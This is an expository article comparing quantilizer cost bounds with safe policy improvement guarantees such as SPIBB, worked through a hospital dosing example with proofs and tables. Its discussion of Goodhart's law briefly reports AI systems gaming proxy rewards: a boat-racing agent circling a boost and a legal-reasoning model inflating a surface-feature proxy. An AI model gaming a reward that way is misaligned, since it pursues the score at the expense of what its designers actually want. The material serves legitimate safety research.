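# Quantilizer cost bounds compared with safe policy improvement guarantees

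## Two guarantees measured against a trusted baseline

A quantilizer is a design for an AI system that picks at random among the higher-scoring actions of a trusted source, such as a group of human experts, instead of always taking the action with the highest score. Safe policy improvement is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards. These methods use recorded data to learn a new way of acting and guarantee, with high probability, that it will do at least about as well as the old one. Both approaches start from a trusted way of acting, the baseline, and come with a mathematical guarantee about what happens when a system departs from it. The quantilizer's guarantee limits harm that nobody has measured, while safe policy improvement limits how far the system can fall short of the baseline on the rewards recorded in the data.

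Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 times its doctors chose a low, moderate or high dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. A computer scores each dose by the patient's blood pressure an hour later. The score leaves out kidney damage, which appears weeks later and is not in the records. The hospital wants software that chooses doses better than its doctors, but its managers want some assurance before they switch it on. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes this as the usual position of companies, hospitals and investors, which have data from their current strategy but whose managers seldom let an untested one run without a performance guarantee.

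One supplier might promise that the software will cause, on average, at most ten times the kidney damage that the doctors cause. This promise covers a harm that is missing from the records, but it allows a tenfold increase. A quantilizer supports promises of this kind. Another supplier might promise that, with 95 per cent probability, the average score will fall no more than half a point below the doctors'. This promise is much tighter but does not cover kidney damage, and it is the kind that safe policy improvement supports.

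### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to every action in every situation. For a patient with low blood pressure, the doctors' policy might be a moderate dose 70 per cent of the time, a low dose 25 per cent and a high dose 5 per cent. The *baseline*, b, is the trusted policy or distribution of actions used as the standard of comparison, which here is what the doctors do. It need not exist as a formula. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024), which tests its method on medical data, notes that we can't expect to know the functional form of doctors' behaviour. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) lists dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management as other fields where people supervise the data collection and the baseline stays unknown.

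The *proxy* is the score or reward that the system receives, which may differ from what its designers want. In the hospital it is the blood-pressure score. The *true cost* of an action is the amount, zero or more, by which the proxy overstates the action's real value. Some invented numbers for the three doses:

| Dose | Doctors' probability | Score (proxy) | Real value | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
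| Low | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.70 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| High | 0.05 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The high dose scores best, but it is the worst of the three because it damages the kidneys. The doctors use it only one time in twenty, so their expected true cost is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The letter k stands for an upper limit on that expected cost, and a hospital with good reason to trust its doctors might set k at 0.3. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) draws a similar line between an explicit reward, which the agent receives, and an implicit reward, which is unwritten and must be conveyed through the demonstrators' behaviour.

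The *density ratio* π(a)/b(a) is how many times more likely a new policy π is than the baseline b to take an action a. If the software gives the high dose half the time, its density ratio for that dose is 0.5/0.05 = 10, and the expected true cost rises tenfold to 2.5. A density-ratio cap is a limit on the density ratio that holds for every action. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls the density ratio the likelihood ratio.

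So far there has been one decision per patient. The standard model for longer courses of treatment is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. If a nurse reads a patient's blood pressure every hour, the reading is the state and the dose is the action. A moderate dose might then change a low reading to a normal one with probability 0.6, whatever happened earlier in the day.

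The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, three hourly scores of 6 are worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26. The *return* of a policy is the expected value of this discounted sum. When each patient receives a single dose, nothing is discounted and the return is the average score, which is 5.6 for the doctors in the table.

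### Why hard selection favours a proxy's errors

An action can rank at the top because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. Mild selection picks both kinds. Stricter selection keeps only actions with extreme scores, and if large errors are more common than large real gains, most of those actions will be errors. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Checking the proxy's average accuracy on ordinary behaviour offers little protection. If the baseline takes an action once in 10,000 times and the proxy overrates it by 1,000 points, the action adds only 0.1 to the average error, but a system that searches for the highest score will take it every time.

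*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A text generator has three possible outputs, with baseline probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy gives 60 per cent weight to true value and 40 per cent to a spurious feature that is abundant in the third output, so the three outputs score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Under the baseline distribution, the proxy correlates positively with true value and ranks the two common outputs correctly. But a system that maximizes the proxy always produces the third output, which lowers expected true value from 0.743 to 0.4.

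Trained systems do much the same. Carey recalls an agent that maximized its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling to hit one boost repeatedly, never completing the race. *Better Call Reward* (2026) measured a similar case in legal reasoning, using a proxy that rewarded surface features of an answer, including citations, legalese and length. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward oscillated near zero. The training did not visibly harm the true reward, but the proxy gains were unrelated to it.

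Whether optimization wastes effort or does damage depends on how often extreme errors occur. According to results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting on the proxy stays useful when extreme real values are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, hard selection first becomes useless and then lowers the real value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, within its formal model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes expected proxy reward causes catastrophe unless its designers used an astronomical number of bits to specify the proxy. It also proves that, however few bits the designers use, some proxy beats today's level of performance if they constrain the agent's capabilities enough. This constraint is a soft one that keeps the agent close to a reference distribution. A quantilizer also stays close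 to a reference distribution, but through a hard limit.

### The two guarantees

A q-quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the baseline's probability, and samples from what is left in the baseline's own proportions. With q = 0.1 in the hospital, the high dose fills 0.05 of the top tenth and the moderate dose fills the other 0.05, so the software gives each of them half the time. The guarantee is that the quantilizer's expected true cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's. In symbols, with Q for the quantilizer's distribution over actions and E for an average:

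E_Q[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_b[c], for every cost function c ≥ 0

A quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the baseline's probability, so no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. This cap on the density ratio means that if the baseline's expected true cost is at most k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q. In the example, the cost rises from 0.25 to 2.5, which is the limit.

The bound is appealing largely because it holds for every cost function. The designers do not need to know what the proxy omits or which actions the omission affects, as long as they believe that the baseline incurs little of the omitted cost. However, limiting the cost does not guarantee an improvement over the baseline. In this example, the quantilizer's average real value is 4.5, lower than the doctors' 5.35.

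Safe policy improvement promises that the new policy's return will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be no more than ζ below the baseline's. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition in a form that comes to this:

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ is the return in the real environment, π the learned policy, ζ the margin and δ the permitted chance of failure. Failure is possible because the ten thousand records are a finite sample, in which a poor dose may look good by chance. With ζ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the average score will be at least 5.1. A safe policy improvement algorithm can meet the condition without improving anything, because ζ allows a small loss.

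The return can be measured. An algorithm can use the scores in the hospital's records to estimate what another policy would earn and how far off that estimate may be, and the hospital can check the result after deployment. True cost is not recorded. Work on safe policy improvement assumes that the recorded reward is the one people care about. Petrik and colleagues explicitly assume that the true reward is known and treat only the transition probabilities as uncertain. Galesloot and colleagues also take the reward function as known.

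In the hospital this assumption is false. About 500 of the 10,000 records concern the high dose, which may well be enough to establish correctly that giving it to everyone would raise the average score from 5.6 to 8. The guarantee therefore holds, but the expected true cost rises from 0.25 to 5, twenty times the doctors' figure. Collecting more records of the same kind would only increase the algorithm's statistical confidence in its choice. Galesloot and colleagues make a related criticism of a leading method of this kind, in which "safety" means approximate improvement over a policy assumed to be safe, with no lower bound on how safe the result is. Their remedy requires someone to specify in advance which states are unsafe.

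The quantilizer's bound contains no δ and needs no minimum number of records, but the hospital needs a value for k to turn the bound into a figure for kidney damage, and the records do not supply one. Any argument that k is small has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from long experience of patients treated by these doctors.

### Where the two ideas come from

Jessica Taylor developed quantilizers as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong, lists two of her posts. The post of 28 September 2015 showed that quantilizers maximize expected utility under a limit on cost, and the one of 9 January 2016 recast them as a way to avoid Goodhart's law. Her paper went to a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI-16 conference. Its abstract, reprinted in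 MIRI's *New paper*, gives the motivating example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor had much more powerful systems in mind than those of 2016, and LessWrong's page still describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Safe policy improvement grew out of more immediate concerns. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) aims to make reinforcement learning usable where a bad policy would be costly or dangerous, and tests its algorithm on digital marketing data from a Fortune 20 company. The user chooses a minimum return and a δ, and the probability that the algorithm proposes a policy below that minimum is at most δ. To evaluate a candidate, the algorithm reweights each recorded sequence of decisions by the product of the density ratios along it, which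 corrects for the data having come from a different policy. If no candidate passes, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

Petrik and colleagues objected to this choice between adopting a new policy whole and changing nothing. Their method builds a model of the environment with known error bounds and mixes the two policies state by state, keeping the baseline where the model is unreliable. However, they prove that finding the best mixture is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) presents SPIBB, a rule that needs much less computation and copies the baseline wherever there is too little data.

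The two lines of work have overlapped at least once. Carey reports that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017 while working on planning with learned models. Their proxy was the return the model predicted for a policy, so they had to guard against errors that arose because the model represented the environment poorly. Safe policy improvement uses statistics to handle the same kind of error.

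## The quantilizer bound on expected cost

The quantilizer's guarantee follows from arithmetic on the baseline's probabilities, and the proof takes only a few lines once the definition is exact.

### Definition and proof

Write U(a) for the proxy score of an action a, and let q be a number above 0 and no greater than 1. List the baseline's actions from the highest score to the lowest, with ties in any order, and add up their baseline probabilities on the way down. Call the action at which the running total first reaches q the cut-off action. The q-quantilizer, Q, has these probabilities:

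- above the cut-off, Q(a) = b(a)/q
- at the cut-off, Q(a) = whatever remains to bring the total to 1
- below the cut-off, Q(a) = 0

With q = 0.25 in the hospital, the running total is 0.05 after the high dose and 0.75 after the moderate dose, so the moderate dose is the cut-off action. The software gives the high dose with probability 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 and the moderate dose with probability 0.8, and never gives the low dose. Setting q = 1 reproduces the baseline. As q shrinks towards 0, the quantilizer eventually chooses only the highest-scoring action that the baseline ever takes.

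The proof first shows that Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every action. Above the cut-off the two sides are equal, and below it Q(a) is zero. The baseline probabilities of the cut-off action and the actions above it sum to at least q, so the cut-off action's own baseline probability is at least q minus the total above it. Dividing by q shows that b(a)/q is at least 1 minus the probability Q assigns to the actions above. Q assigns exactly this remainder to the cut-off action, so the inequality holds for that action too.

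Now take any cost function c that is never negative, multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (b(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · E_b[c]

Multiplying by c(a) preserves the inequality only because c(a) is never negative. A negative cost, which is a hidden benefit, would reverse the inequality, and allowing hidden benefits changes the guarantee substantially.

The same result can be explained more intuitively. The doctors behave as the quantilizer does a fraction q of the time, and choose lower-scoring doses the rest of the time. Their expected cost is therefore q times the quantilizer's plus (1 − q) times the expected cost of those other choices. Since costs are never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the doctors'. It reaches that limit when all the cost comes from the top-scoring actions, as it does in the hospital. If cost is independent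 of score, the quantilizer's expected cost is the same as the baseline's.

The bound is inversely proportional to q, so MIRI notes that a 0.01-quantilizer may have up to 100 times the baseline's expected cost. This bound applies to a single choice, and the factors can multiply over a series of separate choices.

### Why no other policy does better

A cap on the density ratio implies the cost bound, and the converse also holds. Suppose a policy π meets the bound for every non-negative cost function, yet takes some action a* with probability greater than b(a*)/q. Consider a cost of 1/b(a*) on that action and zero on all others. The baseline's expected cost is b(a*) × 1/b(a*) = 1, while the policy's is π(a*)/b(a*), which exceeds 1/q and contradicts the assumption. If the baseline never takes a*, a cost that is positive only on a* gives the baseline an expected cost of zero and the policy an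 expected cost above zero, so the policy's expected cost exceeds every finite multiple of the baseline's.

The cost function in this proof is plausible. The hospital's is similar, since only the high dose causes kidney damage.

The quantilizer therefore has the highest expected proxy score of all policies that meet the bound for every cost function. Under any such policy, no action can have a probability greater than b(a)/q. With q = 0.1, these limits are 0.5 for the high dose, 7 for the moderate dose and 2.5 for the low dose, so only the high dose's limit matters, since probabilities cannot exceed 1. The quantilizer is defined to give the highest-scoring action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities sum to 1. Any other distribution gives probability to a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its limit, so moving some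 of that probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the expected score.

One reader of *explained simply quantilizers*, a short web introduction, asked why the system should choose at random when it could always take the action at the 95th percentile. That action may be rare under the baseline, which would make the density ratio of always taking it, 1/b(a), large, and the cost function could put all the harm on that action. Another reader suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles to avoid the most extreme scores. This band contains a tenth of the baseline's probability, so its density ratio has the same cap of 10 as the top tenth, but its average score is lower. The band could still be the better choice if the designers had reason to think that hidden costs are concentrated at the extreme scores, but the theorem assumes only that the cost function is never negative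 and that its baseline average is low.

The cap is also relevant to an old objection to *satisficing*, which means accepting any action that is good enough. The objection is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would very probably reach the satisficer's threshold. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing that may avoid this problem, provided that handing the task to a maximizer is very unlikely under the baseline. If the trusted experts would do it one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most one time in 100,000, however high the proxy score.

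Some other ways of staying close to a baseline lack this property. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, developers often penalize KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy. Suppose a policy takes some action 10 per cent of the time that the baseline takes once in a million, and otherwise follows the baseline. Its KL divergence is about 1.06, less than half the 2.30 of a typical 0.1-quantilizer. But its density ratio for the rare action is 100,000, so its expected cost can be 100,000 times the baseline's.

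A quantilizer also doesn't need a complete list of actions. One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* describes how to build one from a language model. The designers train the model to imitate people they trust, estimate from samples the score that marks the top fraction q, and then keep sampling until an output beats that score. This takes about 1/q samples for each output. The bound is then relative to the model's behavior, not the people's. If the model takes some harmful action three times as often as the people do, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it thirty times as often as they do.

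The same commenter mentions best-of-N sampling, a simpler and nearly as good method that draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its baseline probability. Best-of-N sampling therefore meets the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, but its average proxy score is somewhat lower. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of ten samples scores 0.91 on average and a 0.1-quantilizer scores 0.95.

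### A game against the worst true objective

The cost bound alone gives no reason to prefer one value of q to another, or to switch the system on at all. In January 2016 Taylor restated the result as a game that settles both questions. The agent knows the proxy U but not the true value V. It knows only that the two differ little on average under the baseline:

E_b[ |U − V| ] ≤ k

The agent chooses a distribution π over actions and a probability of acting at all, where doing nothing is worth 0. An opponent then picks the true value V, within the limit k, to make the agent's result as bad as possible. The opponent need not be real, but the agent plays as if there were one because it has no other information about where the proxy's errors lie.

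The opponent would never make an action better than its proxy score, since this would help the agent and use up some of the permitted error. Every error is therefore an overstatement, and V = U − c for some true cost c whose baseline average is at most k. The most damaging way to spend this allowance is to put all of it on the action with the highest density ratio. A cost of k/b(a) on an action a costs the baseline exactly k and the agent k × π(a)/b(a). If the agent acts, its guaranteed value is therefore

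E_π[U] − k × (the largest density ratio)

For any cap of 1/q on the density ratio, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score, so the agent only needs to find the q that maximizes E_Q[U] − k/q. It should act if this maximum is positive and do nothing if it is negative. Acting with an intermediate probability never does better, because the guaranteed value is proportional to that probability.

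### Choosing q

Suppose the baseline's proxy scores run evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction q then has scores between 1 − q and 1, which average 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − k/q

A smaller q raises the average score but also raises the limit on cost. The derivative with respect to q is −1/2 + k/q², which is zero at q = √(2k), and the guaranteed value there is 1 − √(2k). With k = 0.005, the best choice is q = 0.1:

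| q | Average score | Limit on expected cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.740 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.100 | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5.000 | −4.0005 |

Most of the gain comes from mild selection. Moving from imitation to the top half adds 0.245 to the guarantee, and moving to the top tenth adds another 0.16. At q = 0.01 the guarantee falls back to its value under imitation, and at q = 0.001 the agent would do better in the worst case by not acting.

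The choice also depends on an estimate of k, the baseline's expected cost, that may be wrong. If the designers choose q = 0.1 and k is really 0.05, ten times what they believed, the quantilizer's guarantee falls to 0.45, the same as imitation's. At k = 0.095, the quantilizer's guarantee is zero, while imitation still guarantees 0.405.

The best q for other sets of scores can be found by going down the ranking and adding actions as long as each one's score is higher than the value guaranteed so far. The guaranteed value is the sum of b(a)·U(a) over the actions kept, minus k, all divided by q. Adding an action increases the sum by b(a)·U(a) and q by b(a), so it raises the guaranteed value only if U(a) is higher than that value. In the example, the process stops at a score of 0.9, which is both the lowest score the quantilizer accepts and the value it guarantees.

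The hospital's managers could apply this rule with k = 0.3 without knowing how the high dose affects the kidneys. The high dose alone gives a guarantee of (0.05 × 8 − 0.3)/0.05 = 2. Adding the moderate dose, which scores 6, raises the guarantee to (0.4 + 4.2 − 0.3)/0.75 = 5.73. Including the low dose, which scores 4, would reduce it, so they would leave that dose out and set q at 0.75. The software would then give the high dose about 7 per cent of the time and the moderate dose otherwise. Its real average value would be 5.8, against 5.35 for the doctors. Setting q at 0.1, which produced the poor result of 4.5, gives a guarantee of 4, compared with 5.3 for imitation. The managers could therefore have rejected that setting in advance.

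For some proxies, no value of q below 1 is good. *When to use quantilization*, an informal companion to Carey's paper, points out that if all actions score about the same, any departure from the baseline risks a loss with no prospect of gain. Full maximization is best if the baseline has no hidden cost and the agent takes only actions that the baseline takes. With a continuous range of actions and any positive k, full maximization is almost never best. For it to be best, the average score of the selected actions would have to grow at least as fast as 1/q as q shrank, which is impossible if the baseline's average score is finite.

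Designers can also end up with a very small q without choosing it. In a short note, Carey observes that a language model such as GPT-3 can count as a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. Conditioning the baseline on an event of probability q multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/q, so the same bound applies. But if the chance that a human would write the prompt is one in a million, the bound allows a millionfold increase in expected cost, which Carey rightly calls a very weak guarantee.

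### When true value can exceed the proxy

In Taylor's setting, hidden effects only ever make an action worse than its score. Carey asks what happens when they can also make it better. His implicit reward, the unwritten part of an action's true value, is I(a) = V(a) − U(a), and it may be positive or negative. In place of a limit on true cost, he assumes a *k-adequate demonstration*, which means that the baseline's average implicit reward is no lower than −k:

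E_b[I] ≥ −k

The doctors' average implicit reward is −0.25, so they demonstrate it k-adequately for any k of 0.25 or more. This condition limits only the average, so a baseline with large hidden harms can meet it if equally large hidden benefits offset them.

The policy with the best guarantee then depends on what the designers can say about the size of the implicit reward. Here m is an upper limit on how far true value can exceed the proxy, and L is an upper limit on how far true value can fall short of it.

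| Known limit | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Excess at most m | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − m(1 − q)/q |
| Shortfall at most L | Full optimization or imitation | The larger of max U − L and E_b[U] − k |
| Neither | Imitation | E_b[U] − k |

The quantilizer's formula follows from the original bound. If I(a) is never more than m, then m − I(a) is never negative, so the bound applies to it as it would to a cost. The average of m − I(a) is at most m + k under the baseline, so it is at most (m + k)/q under the quantilizer. Rearranging gives the extra term m(1 − q)/q. When m is zero, the formula reduces to Taylor's guarantee.

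Carey also shows that no policy whose largest density ratio is 1/q can have a better guarantee than the q-quantilizer. For any such policy that keeps to the baseline's actions, some k-adequately demonstrated implicit reward limits its performance to the q-quantilizer's guarantee or less. A policy that takes an action the baseline never takes has no guarantee at all. This rules out many practical methods. When the range of actions is continuous, the baseline gives each single action a probability of zero, so any algorithm that settles on one action can do arbitrarily badly. Algorithms that maximize a weighted sum of proxy reward and closeness to the demonstrations have this problem. In 2019, every published method Carey knew of for combining imitation with optimization was a variation on such a sum.

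The extra term weakens the guarantee substantially. In the example with scores from 0 to 1 and k = 0.005, if true value can exceed the proxy by up to m = 0.1, the best q rises from 0.1 to 0.46 and the guarantee falls from 0.90 to 0.64. Once m reaches 0.495, the best q is 1 and the quantilizer has no advantage over imitation. The possibility of hidden benefits weakens the guarantee because k now limits only the net effect. Hidden benefits among the baseline's ordinary actions could offset hidden harms among its top-scoring ones, which are the only actions the quantilizer keeps.

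When the designers can limit the shortfall but not the excess, this masking makes intermediate values of q a poor choice. An opponent can place the full shortfall L on every baseline action the quantilizer keeps and offset it with hidden benefits on the actions the quantilizer drops. With L = 0.2, a 0.1-quantilizer then guarantees only 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, and the dropped actions need an average hidden benefit of less than 0.02 for the demonstration to remain adequate. Full optimization has the same shortfall but a higher score, so it guarantees 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If L is greater than 0.505, imitation, which guarantees 0.495, does better than full optimization.

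Carey's theorem, as printed, gives the smaller of the two guarantees as the upper bound for this case. This must be wrong, because optimization and imitation each achieve their own guarantee. His proof produces a weighted average of the two guarantees, so the upper bound should be the larger one. His conclusion that quantilization is not the best choice here still holds.

If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the baseline has a guarantee. Any other policy takes at least one action more often than the baseline and at least one less often. An opponent can assign a huge harm to the first and a huge benefit to the second, so that they cancel under the baseline but leave a net harm under the new policy. Suppose the hospital's doctors give the moderate dose 70 per cent of the time and the low dose 25 per cent, while its software gives them 71 and 24 per cent of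 the time. A hidden harm of 1,429 for each moderate dose and a hidden benefit of 4,000 for each low dose would cancel almost exactly for the doctors. The software would lose about 54 points per patient, and larger hidden effects could increase this loss without limit. Two of the three tasks in Carey's experiments fall under this case, so the quantilizers he tested there had no theoretical guarantee.

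### Large costs that benefits cancel

Taylor herself raised a similar worry about hidden harms and benefits. Most ordinary human actions seem harmless, but each may have very large consequences through *butterfly effects*, in which small differences grow over time. People cannot foresee these consequences, so the consequences don't affect their choices, and over many choices the good and the bad roughly cancel. The expected true cost of ordinary behaviour could therefore be very high even though its net effect is small. A quantilizer might incur most of that cost without the matching benefit.

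Suppose the proxy scores again run from 0 to 1, but half of the baseline's actions also have a hidden effect of +100 and the other half −100. The baseline's average true value is still 0.5. Its expected true cost, which counts only the overstatements, is about 50. The bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore 500, five times the largest cost any single action can have. No value of q gives a positive guarantee, so an agent following Taylor's game would do nothing, although imitating the baseline would have been fine.

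The quantilizer's actual result depends on how the hidden effects relate to the proxy. If they are unrelated, they cancel for the quantilizer as well, and its average true value is 0.95. If the top tenth of scores contains only harmful actions, the average is about −99. It is plausible that the effects are unrelated to the proxy when whoever ranks the actions knows as little about their distant consequences as the people who supplied the baseline, but less plausible when a superintelligent system can predict those consequences. When such a system ranks actions by their expected proxy score, it also sorts them by their long-run effects to the extent that these influence the score, and the cancellation that made the baseline safe may fail. MIRI therefore lists baselines whose ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad among the cases that quantilizers handle poorly.

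For a fully general, autonomous task, *When to use quantilization* concludes that designers should assume no limit in either direction, because an action's effects could spread so far. Imitation would then be the only policy with a guarantee. The paper suggests pursuing projects that imitate human reasoning, such as brain emulation, but adds that these could produce a system that thinks faster than people but not better.

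Narrower tasks may be more suitable, but only if four conditions hold. It must be enough for the system to do somewhat better than a human demonstrator, and the proxy must reward departures from the baseline enough to justify them. The designers must have captured everything important in either the proxy or the demonstrations. The system must also not reduce the frequency of enormous benefits that nobody has noticed. This last condition is the hardest to check, because neither the proxy nor the designers' experience would reveal the loss.

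## Safe policy improvement and the SPIBB algorithm

A quantilizer applies the same limit to every action. SPIBB's limit depends on how often each action appears in the data.

### The formal problem

A safe policy improvement algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and cannot interact with the real environment. It aims to find the policy with the highest return among those whose return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than ζ below the baseline's.

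The probability is over the random draw of the dataset. If we collected many datasets with the baseline policy and ran the algorithm on each one, at most a fraction δ of the resulting policies would perform worse than the baseline by more than ζ. The baseline itself always meets this condition, so the difficulty is finding a better policy that also meets it.

The obvious approach, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL, is to build a model from the records and find the best policy in that model. The estimated probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is the fraction of recorded visits to (s, a) that led to s′, and the estimated reward is the average recorded reward.

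Optimizing a policy in a model estimated from data goes wrong on rare actions. If the data contain a single attempt at some action, and that attempt happened to succeed, the model gives the action a success probability of 1. An optimizer will then favour policies that take it. The same selection effect favours errors in a proxy, but more data would remove the errors in the estimated model.

### Two earlier routes

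Thomas and colleagues reweight the recorded sequences and adopt a candidate policy only if a lower confidence bound on its return is high enough. The version that Laroche and colleagues tested trains a policy on part of the data and mixes it with the baseline in eleven proportions, from 0 to 100 per cent. It then uses the rest of the data to compute a lower bound on each mixture's return and selects the mixture with the highest bound.

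This method needs no model of the environment, so its guarantee extends to problems with infinitely many states. However, its weights can grow very large, because each is the product of the density ratios at every step. If the ratio is 2 at each of 20 steps, the weight is about a million, and a few records can dominate the estimate. The data required grows exponentially with the number of steps. The strictest of the three confidence bounds that Thomas and colleagues proposed was too conservative to use in these tests. With a looser bound, which assumes that average returns follow a normal distribution, the best compromise came at δ = 0.9, or only 10 per cent confidence.

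Petrik and colleagues start from a set of plausible models. For each state-action pair, the set includes every transition distribution within a certain distance of the estimated one, and that distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of visits N grows. The set is wide enough to contain the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm then looks for the policy π that maximizes

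the smallest value of ρ(π, M) − ρ(b, M) over all plausible models M

Here ρ(π, M) is the return of π in the model M. Comparing the two policies inside the same model makes the method less pessimistic. If both policies must pass through a poorly documented state, an unfavourable model lowers both returns and leaves the difference roughly unchanged. Older robust methods maximize the worst-case return without a baseline. Laroche and colleagues tested such a method on a small grid and found that it learned to stay in the well-documented middle and ignore the goal.

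Since the exact problem is NP-hard, Petrik and colleagues also proposed the reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), a shortcut that subtracts κ/√N from the estimated reward of each pair. In theory, κ should be around 100 on that grid, where the only reward is 1, but the method worked well only near κ = 0.003. At 0.004 the penalty kept the agent away from the goal, and at 0.002 it made almost no difference.

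Their analysis also shows that Basic RL is safe if every state-action pair appears often enough in the data, but this almost never happens. Simão and colleagues note that even in very small tasks, at least one pair is usually missing from the data.

### How SPIBB works

SPIBB keeps the idea of a minimum count but lets some pairs fall below it:

1. Count how many times each state-action pair appears in the data.
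2. Mark every pair that appears fewer than N∧ times.
3. Build the estimated model from the records.
4. In each state, give every marked action exactly its baseline probability, and give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the action values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

An action's value is the expected return from taking it once and following the current policy afterwards. If every action in a state is marked, the new policy copies the baseline in that state. The procedure takes hardly more computation than ordinary optimization.

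Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions, two of them rare:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | Data | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | too few | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | enough | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | enough | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | too few | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate is based on too few records, so its probability stays at 0.2. SPIBB also has to keep the probability of action 1 unchanged, even though that action looks worst. The relaxed variant may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so it drops action 1. This variant has no proof of safety, though it usually did better in the experiments.

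In the hospital, where 500 of the 10,000 records concern the high dose, the result depends on the threshold N∧. If N∧ is 1,000, the software keeps giving the high dose 5 per cent of the time and gives everyone else the moderate dose, which raises the average score from 5.6 to 6.1. If N∧ is 100, it gives everyone the high dose, which has the best score.

The density ratio of the high dose is 1 in the first case and 20 in the second. SPIBB has no density-ratio cap for well-documented actions. Given enough data, an action that the baseline takes one time in a thousand can pass the threshold, and the new policy may then take it every time.

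### The theorem

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy falls no more than ζ below the baseline, where

ζ = (4·Vmax/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) ) − G

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and the logarithm is natural. Vmax is an upper bound on the absolute value of any return. The last term, G, is the new policy's improvement over the baseline in the estimated model. It is never negative, because SPIBB may choose the baseline itself.

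The square root bounds how far the estimated transition probabilities can be from the true ones for a state-action pair with N∧ visits. Inside the logarithm, |S|·|A| appears because the bound has to hold for all pairs at once, and 2^|S| appears because it also has to hold for each of the 2^|S| possible sets of next states. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which equals 20 when γ = 0.95, accounts for how small errors add up over an episode.

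Estimates for the rare pairs may be badly wrong, so the proof treats any stretch in which the policy copies the baseline as part of the well-documented action that came before it. The baseline generated the data, so the data include the outcomes of such stretches. In the resulting model, every remaining choice has at least N∧ records. If e is the square root in the formula, the return of any allowed policy in this model is within 2·e·Vmax/(1 − γ) of its true return. Applying this bound to both the new policy and the baseline gives the factor of 4. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 would be enough but have not proved it.

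### How much data the theorem requires

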